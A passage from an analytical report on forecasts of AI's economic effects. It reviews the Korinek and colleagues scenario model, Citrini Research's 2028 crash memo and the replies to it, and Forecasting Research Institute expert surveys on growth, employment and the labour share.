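| Extreme | 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.0061) = 0.148 | 15.9% | 13.4% |

The approximation works well for small changes but overshoots in the extreme scenario because it treats each task's share of total spending as fixed. In the full model, tasks depend on each other, so when one gets much cheaper, people buy only a little more of it and spend less on it. Further savings on that task then matter less. This correction reduces a log gain of 0.30 to about 0.28 and a gain of 0.80 to about 0.66.

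The same correction limits the productivity gain from AI, however cheap AI gets. If AI did 30 percent of human tasks at no cost, the full formula would give a TFP gain of about 49 percent. The remaining tasks, which economists call weak links, would prevent a larger gain.

GDP rises by much more than TFP because investors add capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger, which adds more to GDP than the productivity gain does. Lower employment reduces GDP slightly.

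### Who gets the extra income

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group gain almost nothing. They receive 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large as it would have been without AI. That equals about 60 percent of the smaller economy (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), which is the share they would have had without AI. Capital income is 81 percent higher. The cognitive group's total pay falls by 31 percent, and the other group's rises by nearly the same dollar amount.

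Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. The transfer would be roughly as large as Social Security and Medicare combined. They point out that no country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology, and that American workers hurt by Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated.

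One of the paper's footnotes describes a less dramatic case that may be harder for a government to handle. It combines the substantial scenario's capability, diffusion and gain per task with the extreme scenario's automation share, job search and lack of new tasks, and assumes that capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher, and restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain. That would leave little for anyone else, so a planner who tests a budget only against the three main scenarios would miss this possibility.

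The average wage depends heavily on how much capital investors supply. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for each 1 percent increase in its rental price, which puts the average wage in the extreme scenario 9.7 percent above the no-AI path. If the capital stock rises by only 1 percent, the average wage ends up 9.2 percent below that path. With unlimited capital at an unchanged return, it ends up 30 percent above. They acknowledge that their assumed response is higher than past saving rates would imply over five years, but argue that firms can build data centres in a year or two and raise the money worldwide.

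This defence looks weak once the capital figures are converted to dollars. In the model, capital is worth about three and a half years of output. Without AI, US GDP would be $33.6 trillion in 2030, so the extreme scenario needs roughly $66 trillion of additional capital, and the substantial scenario about $16 trillion. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises an estimate that the five largest cloud companies will invest $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19 percent of all US private fixed investment. At the 2027 rate, the substantial scenario would take nearly three years of all US private fixed investment, on top of what firms would have invested anyway. Versions with scarcer capital, in which the average wage can fall, therefore deserve at least as much attention as the published ones.

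Whether cognitive workers lose mainly pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, cognitive wages would be 42 percent below the no-AI path and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly adjusted, they would be slightly above that path and 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. A government that prepares only for unemployment might therefore be unprepared for lower wages.

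### Why published growth estimates differ so much

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Korinek and colleagues chose their scenarios to cover most of this range.

The modest scenario, the slowest of the three, is close to the estimates of the economist Daron Acemoglu and the OECD. Acemoglu adds up the cost savings on tasks AI can profitably do, much as in the hand calculation above, and gets a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over a decade. The modest scenario produces a similar gain by 2030, so it is somewhat faster than his estimate.

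The substantial scenario corresponds to forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023. Goldman Sachs, for example, expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. That would add up to roughly 8 percent between 2024 and 2030, the same as in the scenario. But the scenario starts slowly and speeds up, with AI adding 3.4 points to annual growth by 2029. A reader can therefore find the Goldman forecast reasonable without accepting the scenario's faster growth late in the decade.

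Korinek and colleagues compare their results for the extreme scenario with models of AGI, including GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI that links investment in computing to automation and growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in GATE may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires 50 to 70 percent automation. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of tasks and growth is 15 percent. The two models also have similar elasticities of substitution, which measure how far one task can make up for another (about 0.6 in GATE and 0.5 in the Anthropic model).

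For the same amount of automation, the two models give results of the same order of magnitude. Most of the gap between Acemoglu and GATE comes from differences in how much work AI takes over and how soon. GATE also lets automation continue into the rest of the economy, whereas Korinek and colleagues limit it to cognitive tasks and stop at 2030.

Weak links, the parts of work that people still have to do, can limit how much AI raises growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI raises output by 4 percent by 2040 and any growth explosion becomes visible only after 2100. Jones, who is also an author of the Anthropic paper, makes the general argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million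 times more productive, because people still do the other parts of the work. Jones accepts that automating intelligence could speed up growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) presents the essay as a case for modest effects in the medium term.

### The dispute over AI that speeds up research

The largest growth estimates assume that AI will speed up AI research, which would produce better AI. Korinek and colleagues find only a small effect from research. In their model, research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so an economy 5 percent larger spends 5 percent more on research. This raises annual total factor productivity growth only from 1.00 to 1.05 percent, and each new idea makes the next one harder to find. By 2030, the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI.

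Korinek and colleagues describe this as probably a lower bound. New ideas in the model make workers more productive but never automate another task, so the main feedback is missing. They say that the scenario's assumed gain per task already includes any gains from self-improving AI, but Anthropic's page states that the extreme scenario would likely require self-improving AI. The most important cause of that scenario is therefore an assumption outside the equations, and the model can't help a planner judge how plausible that assumption is.

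*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek also co-wrote, presents a model that does include the feedback. In this model, discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Infinite growth is impossible in practice, but the simulation suggests that the research effect in the Anthropic model is small because that model leaves out the feedback.

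*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. In a feedback loop, today's output helps make tomorrow's, as happens with most technologies. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but as long as they keep adding staff and chips, this is evidence only of a feedback loop.

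*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) identifies a flaw in simple models of automated research, which imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher in the field. If they couldn't, running more copies of an AI system doesn't substitute for making it more capable. The paper therefore models capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform, separately from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power. An intelligence explosion is harder to achieve if progress mostly makes existing systems more efficient.

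The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. Moll lists five things that would all have to go right, Fortune reports:

- Automation spreads much faster than it ever has.
- People keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap.
- There is enough demand for all the new output.
- No major AI-related cyber incident damages trust and investment.
- AI starts improving itself through automated research.

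In their extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume the first item on Moll's list directly and leave out anything that could violate the third or fourth. They handle the second more cautiously, because people in their model spend a falling share of their income on tasks that get cheaper. Moll's list therefore fairly describes what someone has to believe to treat the extreme scenario as a forecast, though Korinek and colleagues don't present it as one.

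In August 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and others bet $240,000 that US GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that it will. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. His side would win by the start of 2030 under the extreme scenario, since its 15.4 percent growth is a log change, equal to about 16.6 percent in ordinary terms.

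### What US adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 through the polling firm Morning Consult. They asked when AI will match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how much people will use AI, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will take to find a job in a new occupation.

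Respondents disagree widely. Fifty-two percent expect that by 2030 AI will be able to run a small online business profitably with no employees. Thirty-nine percent expect it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, while 40 percent say it never will. About 30 percent think AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent think it at least halves the time. The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks and expects people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do. The median expected job search for a displaced worker is about eight months, compared with three in normal times.

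Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's page gives 10 percent and around 5 percent for the typical respondent, without explaining the difference. According to the page, about a tenth of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

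The survey did not ask about GDP or unemployment, so these figures are not public forecasts of either. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions needed for the calculation, partly because the survey asked some respondents about 2027 instead of 2030. For everything the survey didn't cover, such as the number of new tasks, Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values, which pulls the results towards that scenario.

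The capability answers also depend on how the survey asks the question. Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030, but when asked about their own working hours, they gave a median answer of 27 percent. Using 27 percent would put affected tasks at about 0.17, below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate how much of their own job AI can do, or the eight tasks may be a poor sample of what office workers do. Either way, the survey gives little independent support to the substantial scenario.

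### What the model leaves out

In this model, losing a job has no effect on spending. In reality, people who lose their income buy less, and other firms may then cut jobs too. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce this feedback and list it among possible extensions. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an extreme version, in which output falls because most people can't afford what AI produces and the rich already have all they want. Citrini Research built a scenario around a similar mechanism. Including this feedback would probably lower GDP and raise unemployment in the extreme scenario. However, the model also omits the demand created by data centre construction, so it could be too pessimistic about the next few years.

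None of the three scenarios includes rapid progress in robotics. This assumption matters most for the favourable result in the extreme scenario, where wages outside cognitive work rise by a third because AI doesn't automate those jobs and displaced workers enter them slowly. Capable robots would remove that protection. Korinek and colleagues give robotics as the main reason they stop at 2030, which is sensible, but a pension system or a training programme has to work long after 2030.

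The model's two groups of workers are also too few to show who is harmed. All workers within a group earn the same, so the model leaves out young people struggling to get a first job, whose difficulties are the clearest sign of trouble in current data. Anyone who changes group immediately earns the new group's wage, so in the extreme scenario a laid-off programmer who becomes an electrician earns about 50 percent more than colleagues who kept their jobs. Studies of real displaced workers find that they earn 10 to 20 percent less when they are re-employed, and that those who change occupation lose the most. Anthropic's page suggests nursing as a destination for displaced coders, although the model puts nurses in the cognitive group.

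The model also assumes that displaced workers keep looking for work. In past downturns, many people left the labour force instead. If that happened again, official unemployment would be lower than the scenarios' figures.

Economists who read a draft raised further objections, which Anthropic's page summarises without saying who made them. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink. The model makes growth in these occupations unlikely because it assumes that a 10 percent fall in the cost of a task raises demand for it by only about 5 percent. Some published estimates of this response are more than twice as high. Other reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, or thought the modest one understates what AI has already done. More than one suspected that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress.

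The authors reply that many of these limitations are real and that they plan to address them in later versions. They had already changed the model after reviewers pointed out that AI might raise the return to capital and that wages in the two groups might diverge. The results now include both effects.

Anthropic, an AI developer, paid for this work and sells the technology the paper describes. It could benefit if investors believe AI will transform the economy, and if politicians believe there will be enough money to compensate the losers. The model also uses Anthropic's own data in its estimates of affected tasks and of how often AI works alone. However, the paper includes a scenario in which AI hardly matters, publishes its equations and sources, and reports the settings under which average wages fall. Readers can recalculate its main numbers, as above, and replace the assumptions they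 don't trust.

Anthropic plans to use the model to decide which research on labour-market disruption it funds and which policies it proposes. McCrory told Axios that the scenarios are meant to help people plan, because "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize". The model contains no policy responses, so a government that wants to compare retraining with income support would have to add both.

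## Citrini Research: a scenario in which job losses cut demand

The Anthropic model leaves out what happens to shops and lenders when people who lose their jobs stop spending. In *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, that loss of spending causes a crash. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published the essay on 22 February 2026 under the headline "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". It is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, and the firm calls it a scenario, not a prediction.

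In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2 percent by June 2028, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38 percent from a peak near 8,000 in October 2026. The labour share has dropped from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent. Unemployment and the labour share are close to their levels in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, but the economy booms in that scenario, while in Citrini Research's it enters a recession in 2027. The scenarios differ mainly in whether there is enough demand for what the economy can produce.

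### From layoffs to a crash

The memo begins with AI coding tools, which improve sharply in late 2025. Companies find they could build their own software, so they demand discounts from their suppliers. Software firms also charge per user, so a client that cuts 15 percent of its staff cancels 15 percent of its licences. The software firms then lay off staff and spend part of the savings on AI, and employers of office workers in other industries do the same.

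Citrini Research gives the example of a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI, so its AI budget has quadrupled while the total has fallen from $105 million to $90 million. In the memo, the recession doesn't slow AI spending because firms buy AI to save money, and weak sales give them more reason to save. AI shopping agents also find consumers cheaper deals in the scenario, taking business away from delivery apps, card companies and estate agents.

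The people who lose their jobs in the scenario are often big spenders. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. Such workers push down pay in the jobs they move into, and professionals who still have jobs save more because they fear being next. Those who lose their jobs draw on their savings, which hides the problem for two or three quarters. In the third quarter of 2027, new claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000, the most since April 2020.

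The trouble spreads to finance through private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. These funds have lent heavily to software companies, whose revenue is now falling. Zendesk, which makes customer service software, defaults on a $5 billion loan. Some fund managers own life insurers and have put customers' annuity savings into loans like this one, so regulators require the insurers to hold more capital, and markets crash in November 2027.

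The damage then spreads to mortgages. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco are down 11 percent over the year, and more borrowers are falling behind on their payments, though far fewer than in 2008. If the mortgage market fails too, Citrini Research expects share prices to fall by about 57 percent in total, taking the S&P 500 to around 3,500. Federal revenue is already 12 percent below the official projection, and politicians can't agree on a rescue.

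### Which links rest on data

| Link | Facts the memo starts from | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace office workers | Coding tools improved in late 2025 | Other industries follow within about a year, and few new jobs pay as well |
| Job losses cut spending | The top tenth of earners do over half of consumer spending | A 2 percent fall in white-collar jobs cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent |
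| Firms buy more AI | An invented company's budget | Falling sales never slow AI spending |
| Loans to software firms fail | Private credit exceeds $2.5 trillion, and fund managers own life insurers | Defaults come together and force insurers to raise capital or sell assets |
| Mortgages weaken | Americans owe about $13 trillion, and lenders assume steady incomes | Many of the safest borrowers lose income permanently |
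| Government responds too late | Most federal revenue comes from taxes on work | Congress passes nothing adequate by mid-2028 |

The facts in the middle column show that office workers and lenders are exposed, but not how large the losses would be. For example, the memo's figure of a 3 or 4 percent fall in discretionary spending is hard to reproduce. Citrini Research says white-collar workers make up half of employment and account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending. If 2 percent of them lost their jobs and stopped all such spending, the total would fall by 1.5 percent. It would fall by 3 or 4 percent only if the job losses were mainly among the highest paid, or if other people cut back out of fear. The memo describes both effects but gives no evidence of their size.

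The scenario's early dates already look wrong. In it, the first wave of AI layoffs starts in early 2026, but the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied show no widespread job losses up to June of that year.

In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, economics writer Smith (2026) separates the claim that AI will disrupt many industries from the claim that this will crash the economy. Smith objects that the second claim has no explicit model behind it, so readers have to guess why the crash happens.

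### The market reaction and the White House's reply

The essay came out on a Sunday. On Monday the S&P 500 lost 1 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7 percent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026), which cited President Trump's new tariffs as well as worries about AI. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the essay the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that this may have been the first such dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

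The essay's influence is hard to judge from the size of the fall, because AI worries were moving markets before it appeared. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that the S&P 500 dropped 1.6 percent on 12 February as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. Smith offers better evidence, pointing out that shares in many companies named in the essay fell, including DoorDash, even though the essay contained no news about them. Traders probably read it and sold those shares, but its effect on the market as a whole is much less certain.

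Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Bloomberg that the essay "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. Yared argued that AI will either raise production, income and spending or fall short of its promise. This omits the case the essay describes, in which AI raises production but the gains go to people who spend less of them.

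The memo also describes two fictional bills, one that would tax AI computing to support displaced workers and one that would give the public a stake in AI's profits. Real politicians have made similar proposals. Representative Greg Casar wants to tax tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure usage, and spend the money on a jobs programme. Fortune (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund. The similarity isn't evidence that the memo influenced either politician.

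### Where the lost wages go

The company in Citrini Research's example cuts its wage bill by $30 million. Half of that goes to AI suppliers, who pay staff, chipmakers and builders. The other half becomes profit or lower prices. Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, made this the main point of its published reply. Every sale is also somebody's purchase, so if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too.

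This argument defeats one idea in the essay, "ghost GDP" (output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates), but it doesn't rule out a recession. If people stop buying, firms produce less than they could, output and spending fall together, and the accounts still balance. Citrini Research is muddled on this, because it describes a shrinking economy in its memo but also insists that "the output is still there".

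In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman makes a different objection, that the gains from AI lower prices, so people who keep their jobs can buy more. Citrini Research's own examples support this. If an AI agent cuts the commission on a $500,000 house from 2.5 to 1 percent, an estate agent loses $7,500, but the buyer or seller has $7,500 more to spend on something else. Krugman can't think of a case in which technology caused a crisis by disrupting an industry. Streaming destroyed video rental shops, for instance, without causing one. The precedent is weak, though, because video rental was a tiny industry and office work is about half of US employment.

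Governments and central banks would also respond. Citadel Securities expects democracies to limit the damage through regulation and public spending. The memo correctly argues that cutting interest rates can't make human intelligence scarce again. Lower rates wouldn't give the product manager her old job back, but they could get other people to borrow and spend enough to prevent a general slump.

On the speed of adoption, Citadel Securities cites survey data in which the share of adults using AI every day at work is fairly stable. It also argues that wider use would raise the price of computing power until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks. In the memo, AI does the product manager's work for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, so on those figures the price could rise 75-fold before she became the cheaper option. In a later note from the same firm, *The Economics of Intelligence*, Flight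 (2026) improves the argument by questioning the starting price. Long, complex tasks use far more computing power than short ones, and by mid-April Uber's technology chief had already used up the budget he thought he would need.

Flight also reports that between May 2025 and April 2026 US job postings rose 18 percent in software and in accountancy, and 9 percent in customer service and in banking and finance, while postings overall fell 4 percent. This is good evidence against rapid displacement so far, but weaker evidence about young workers, because the totals don't separate junior jobs from senior ones.

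### When demand could still fall short

Citadel Securities concludes that a sustained fall in demand would need faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. But a recession of a year or two, which is all the memo describes by June 2028, could happen without all of these conditions. Unemployment rose almost as high after the 2008 financial crisis as it does in the memo, although machines had not replaced most workers.

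Demand could fall short if income shifts from workers to owners of capital, who save more of it. Citadel Securities accepts that people spend less of an extra dollar of capital income than of wages. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 50. Moving 10 percent of national income from workers to owners, as in the memo, would then cut consumption by 4 percent of GDP. AI investment was about 2 percent of GDP in early 2026, so it would have to triple to offset that cut by itself.

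AI investment barely grows in the memo. Cloud companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year, compared with the $650 billion that Citadel Securities gives for AI investment in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with companies quadrupling their AI budgets, and it is well below the $1.09 trillion estimate for 2027 that Windfall Trust summarises. More investment would leave a smaller shortfall in demand, at least while construction continued.

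A central bank would normally close such a shortfall in demand by cutting interest rates, which encourages borrowing and discourages saving. It can't cut them far below zero, because people would hold cash instead, so a shortfall is more dangerous if rates are already near zero when it begins. In the memo, the ten-year government bond yield falls only to 3.2 percent by early 2027, which suggests that the Federal Reserve would still have some room to cut.

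Krugman allows one exception to the argument about prices. If the people and firms that lose from AI carry a lot of debt, they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. Krugman sees no evidence for this, but it is close to what the second half of the memo describes. A former product manager who earns $45,000 and owes $3,500 a month on a mortgage has $3,000 a year left for everything else, before tax. Neither side gave enough attention to whether there would be enough such households to cause a recession, which mortgage data could help to answer.

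The last condition is a slow fiscal response. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calculates that the labour share would have to fall from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year before federal tax revenue dropped, because growth would otherwise add about $0.2 trillion to revenue. On these figures, each lost point of labour share reduces revenue by roughly 0.8 percent. A ten-point fall would reduce it by about 8 percent, and a recession could plausibly account for the rest of the memo's 12 percent shortfall. The fiscal part of the scenario is therefore less far-fetched than much of the rest. However, a government that can borrow doesn't have to wait for tax revenue before it helps people, so the shortfall would make things worse only if politicians treated it as a reason to limit that help.

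### Using the story in planning

A story can show how money moves through particular institutions, which a model with two groups of workers and no lenders can't do. Citrini Research's memo suggests several stress tests. A bank supervisor could estimate how many of the safest mortgages would fail in districts where over 40 percent of people work in technology or finance. Insurance regulators could add up how much annuity money is invested in loans to software companies. States that depend on income tax could check their budgets against a fall in professional pay, and India could do the same for its IT services exports, which the memo puts at over $200 billion a year. These tests are useful even if the full chain of events is very unlikely.

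The full chain is much less likely than any one part of it. If each of the six links in the table had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, all six would happen only about 12 percent of the time. Readers tend to find the full story more likely than its parts, because invented headlines and exact figures such as 487,000 benefit claims make it easier to picture. Bloch's reply, *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, uses the same format and starts from the same premise but ends in prosperity. Both stories are reasonably coherent, so a planner has to look at evidence on saving, debt and investment to judge which is more likely.

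## The Forecasting Research Institute: what experts expect under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) wrote three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked several hundred people how likely each one was, whereas Citrini Research gave no probabilities for its crash scenario. Respondents also forecast what the US economy would look like in 2030 and 2050 under each scenario. These conditional forecasts let readers separate two reasons for expecting little economic change: doubt that AI will become very capable, and doubt that very capable AI would change the economy much.

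### Respondents and scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample has five groups:

- 69 economists
- 27 people who work at AI companies
- 25 AI policy researchers, mostly at think tanks (the results usually combine them with the company staff as "AI experts")
- 38 "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments
- 401 members of the US public

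Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour, superforecasters $60 an hour, and members of the public $30 or $40 in total. The survey took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues offered prizes for the best written explanations but not for accuracy, because nobody can score a forecast for 2050 for many years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the first group as "leading economists", which is generous because only 2 of the 69 came from the list of well-known economists and 63 percent had never published in one of the field's top five journals. About 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey. The economists who finished it were younger and more often European than those on the invitation lists, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to responses from under-represented regions and experience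 levels.

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Makes rapid advances in solar cells with human lab assistants | Cuts years of research to days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | Does half of those that take a person a day | Does almost all that take up to five days | Does them at least as well as any human freelancer |
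| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Need only a publisher's normal editing | Match Pulitzer Prize winners |
| Robots | Load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Cars | Can't yet drive themselves everywhere | Drive anywhere a person can | Are also 99.9 percent safer than human drivers |

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, not how widely people use it. AI counts as able to do a task if it does the task about as reliably as a professional and the computing costs no more than the professional's pay.

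### Modest forecasts for extraordinary AI

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. AI experts gave the rapid scenario an only slightly higher chance, 16 percent. In the table below, "overall" means the forecast economists gave after considering all the possibilities. Growth rates are annual averages for the five years before each date.

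| Economists' median forecast | Recent | 2030 overall | 2030 if rapid | 2050 overall | 2050 if slow | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
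| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 80.0% |

Growth of 2.5 percent is higher than in eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues looked at, all eight of which were about 2 percent. In their written explanations, economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to hold growth back.

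The forecasts for the rapid scenario are more surprising. Growth of 3.5 percent would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast, but the United States grew faster after the Second World War. Anthropic's extreme scenario has 15 percent growth by 2029, with AI able to do only half of all tasks. Slow adoption probably explains much of the difference. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected generative AI to assist with only 24 percent of working hours in 2030.

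Part of the difference for 2030 may come from the dates in the questions. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth question covers the five years up to the start of 2030. An economist who thought the best systems would arrive late in the decade could reasonably forecast little extra growth. The 2050 forecasts don't have this problem, but the forecast for the rapid scenario is still only one percentage point above the overall forecast.

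In the forecasts, labor force participation changes much more than unemployment. Economists seem to expect many people who lose work to stop looking for it. A benefit that starts automatically when unemployment reaches 8 percent would never start in the median forecast, even as participation fell to its lowest level since the 1960s.

Karger and colleagues put the jobs lost to AI by 2050 at around 10 million. They subtract labour force participation in the rapid scenario (55.0 percent) from participation in the slow one (59.2 percent). The 4.2-point difference, applied to 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which they round down. This figure measures the difference in the size of the labour force rather than the number of jobs lost, and the two scenarios could differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

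The estimate also depends on the weighting. When Karger and colleagues adjusted their sample, the economists' median for the rapid scenario fell from 58 to 55 percent. The adjusted figure is still plausible, because AI experts and superforecasters gave 54 and 54.6 percent without weighting.

Budget planners might worry more about the gap between the economists' forecasts and those of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The CBO expects labor force participation to be about 62 percent in 2050, three percentage points higher than economists expect even if AI progress is slow. That difference is more than half as large as the effect attributed to AI.

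### How wide the range is

The next table gives median forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario. The typical respondent gave an 80 percent chance that the result would fall within the range in brackets.

| Group | GDP growth | Participation | Wealth held by the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) | 55.0% (45.5 to 61.0) | 80.0% (69.9 to 85.2) |
| AI experts | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) | 54.0% (45.7 to 61.3) | 80.1% (70.0 to 90.0) |
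| Economists and AI experts together | 4.0% (1.5 to 7.0) | 55.0% (45.7 to 61.0) | 80.0% (70.0 to 88.0) |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) | 54.6% (46.8 to 63.0) | 75.0% (65.0 to 85.0) |
| Public | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) | 58.0% (53.3 to 62.5) | 80.0% (73.0 to 85.3) |

The paper's abstract gives growth of around 4 percent, which is the figure for all experts together. Economists alone expected 3.5 percent.

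The bottom of the economists' range for labour force participation matters more to a planner than the median. If participation fell to 45.5 percent, the labour force would have about 45 million fewer people, based on today's adult population. The richest tenth last held 80 percent of US wealth in 1939, so the median forecast for wealth is also near the limit of what the US has experienced in modern times.

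Economists who forecast fast growth also tended to forecast low labor force participation. About a quarter of economists expected growth of at least 5 percent by 2030 in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 47 percent, compared with 58 percent among the others. A finance ministry that tests its budget against an AI boom should therefore assume fewer workers in the same test.

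### What the economists disagree about

Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2 percent without rapid AI progress and 3 percent with it. One gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other gives it 30 percent. Their overall forecasts are then 2.1 and 2.3 percent, so their disagreement about AI has little effect on the growth they expect.

Now suppose both give rapid progress a 20 percent chance, but one thinks it would bring 3 percent growth and the other 7 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 3.0 percent, a larger gap that comes from their disagreement about economics.

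The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They pool the economists' forecasts and divide up the variance, a measure of how spread out they are. For growth to 2030, it breaks down as follows:

- **79 percent** is each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario.
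- **16 percent** is disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario.
- **5 percent** is the difference between scenarios. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of this.

The last figure is easy to check. The rapid scenario has a 14 percent chance, and economists expect growth to be about one percentage point higher in it than in the other two. The variance between scenarios is therefore about 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12, or about 5 percent of the total variance of about 2.2.

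If the economists expected rapid progress to add five percentage points to growth instead of one, the between-scenario share would be nearly 60 percent. The finding therefore depends on their view that even extraordinary AI would add about a point to growth, and it isn't evidence that AI capability matters little.

I would also qualify the paper's claim that economists mainly disagree about the effects of "highly capable AI systems".

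Of the 16 percent, about 10 points come from disagreement about growth under slow or moderate progress, and fewer than 6 from disagreement about the rapid scenario. Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary disagreement about immigration, ageing or trade. The analysis combines the slow and moderate scenarios because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall. Based on the median forecasts, separating them would raise the between-scenario share from 5 to about 8 percent.

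Despite these objections, a government that put all its effort into predicting AI capability would still not know what growth to expect. The pooled growth forecast has a standard deviation of 1.49 points. Learning that progress would be slow or moderate would reduce it only to 1.36, and learning that it would be rapid would raise it to 1.98. The government would also need evidence on how fast firms adopt AI, whether new jobs appear and whether displaced workers keep looking for work. Tracking capability is still worthwhile as a warning, because labor force participation could collapse in the rapid scenario.

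### The scenarios compared with AI in December 2026

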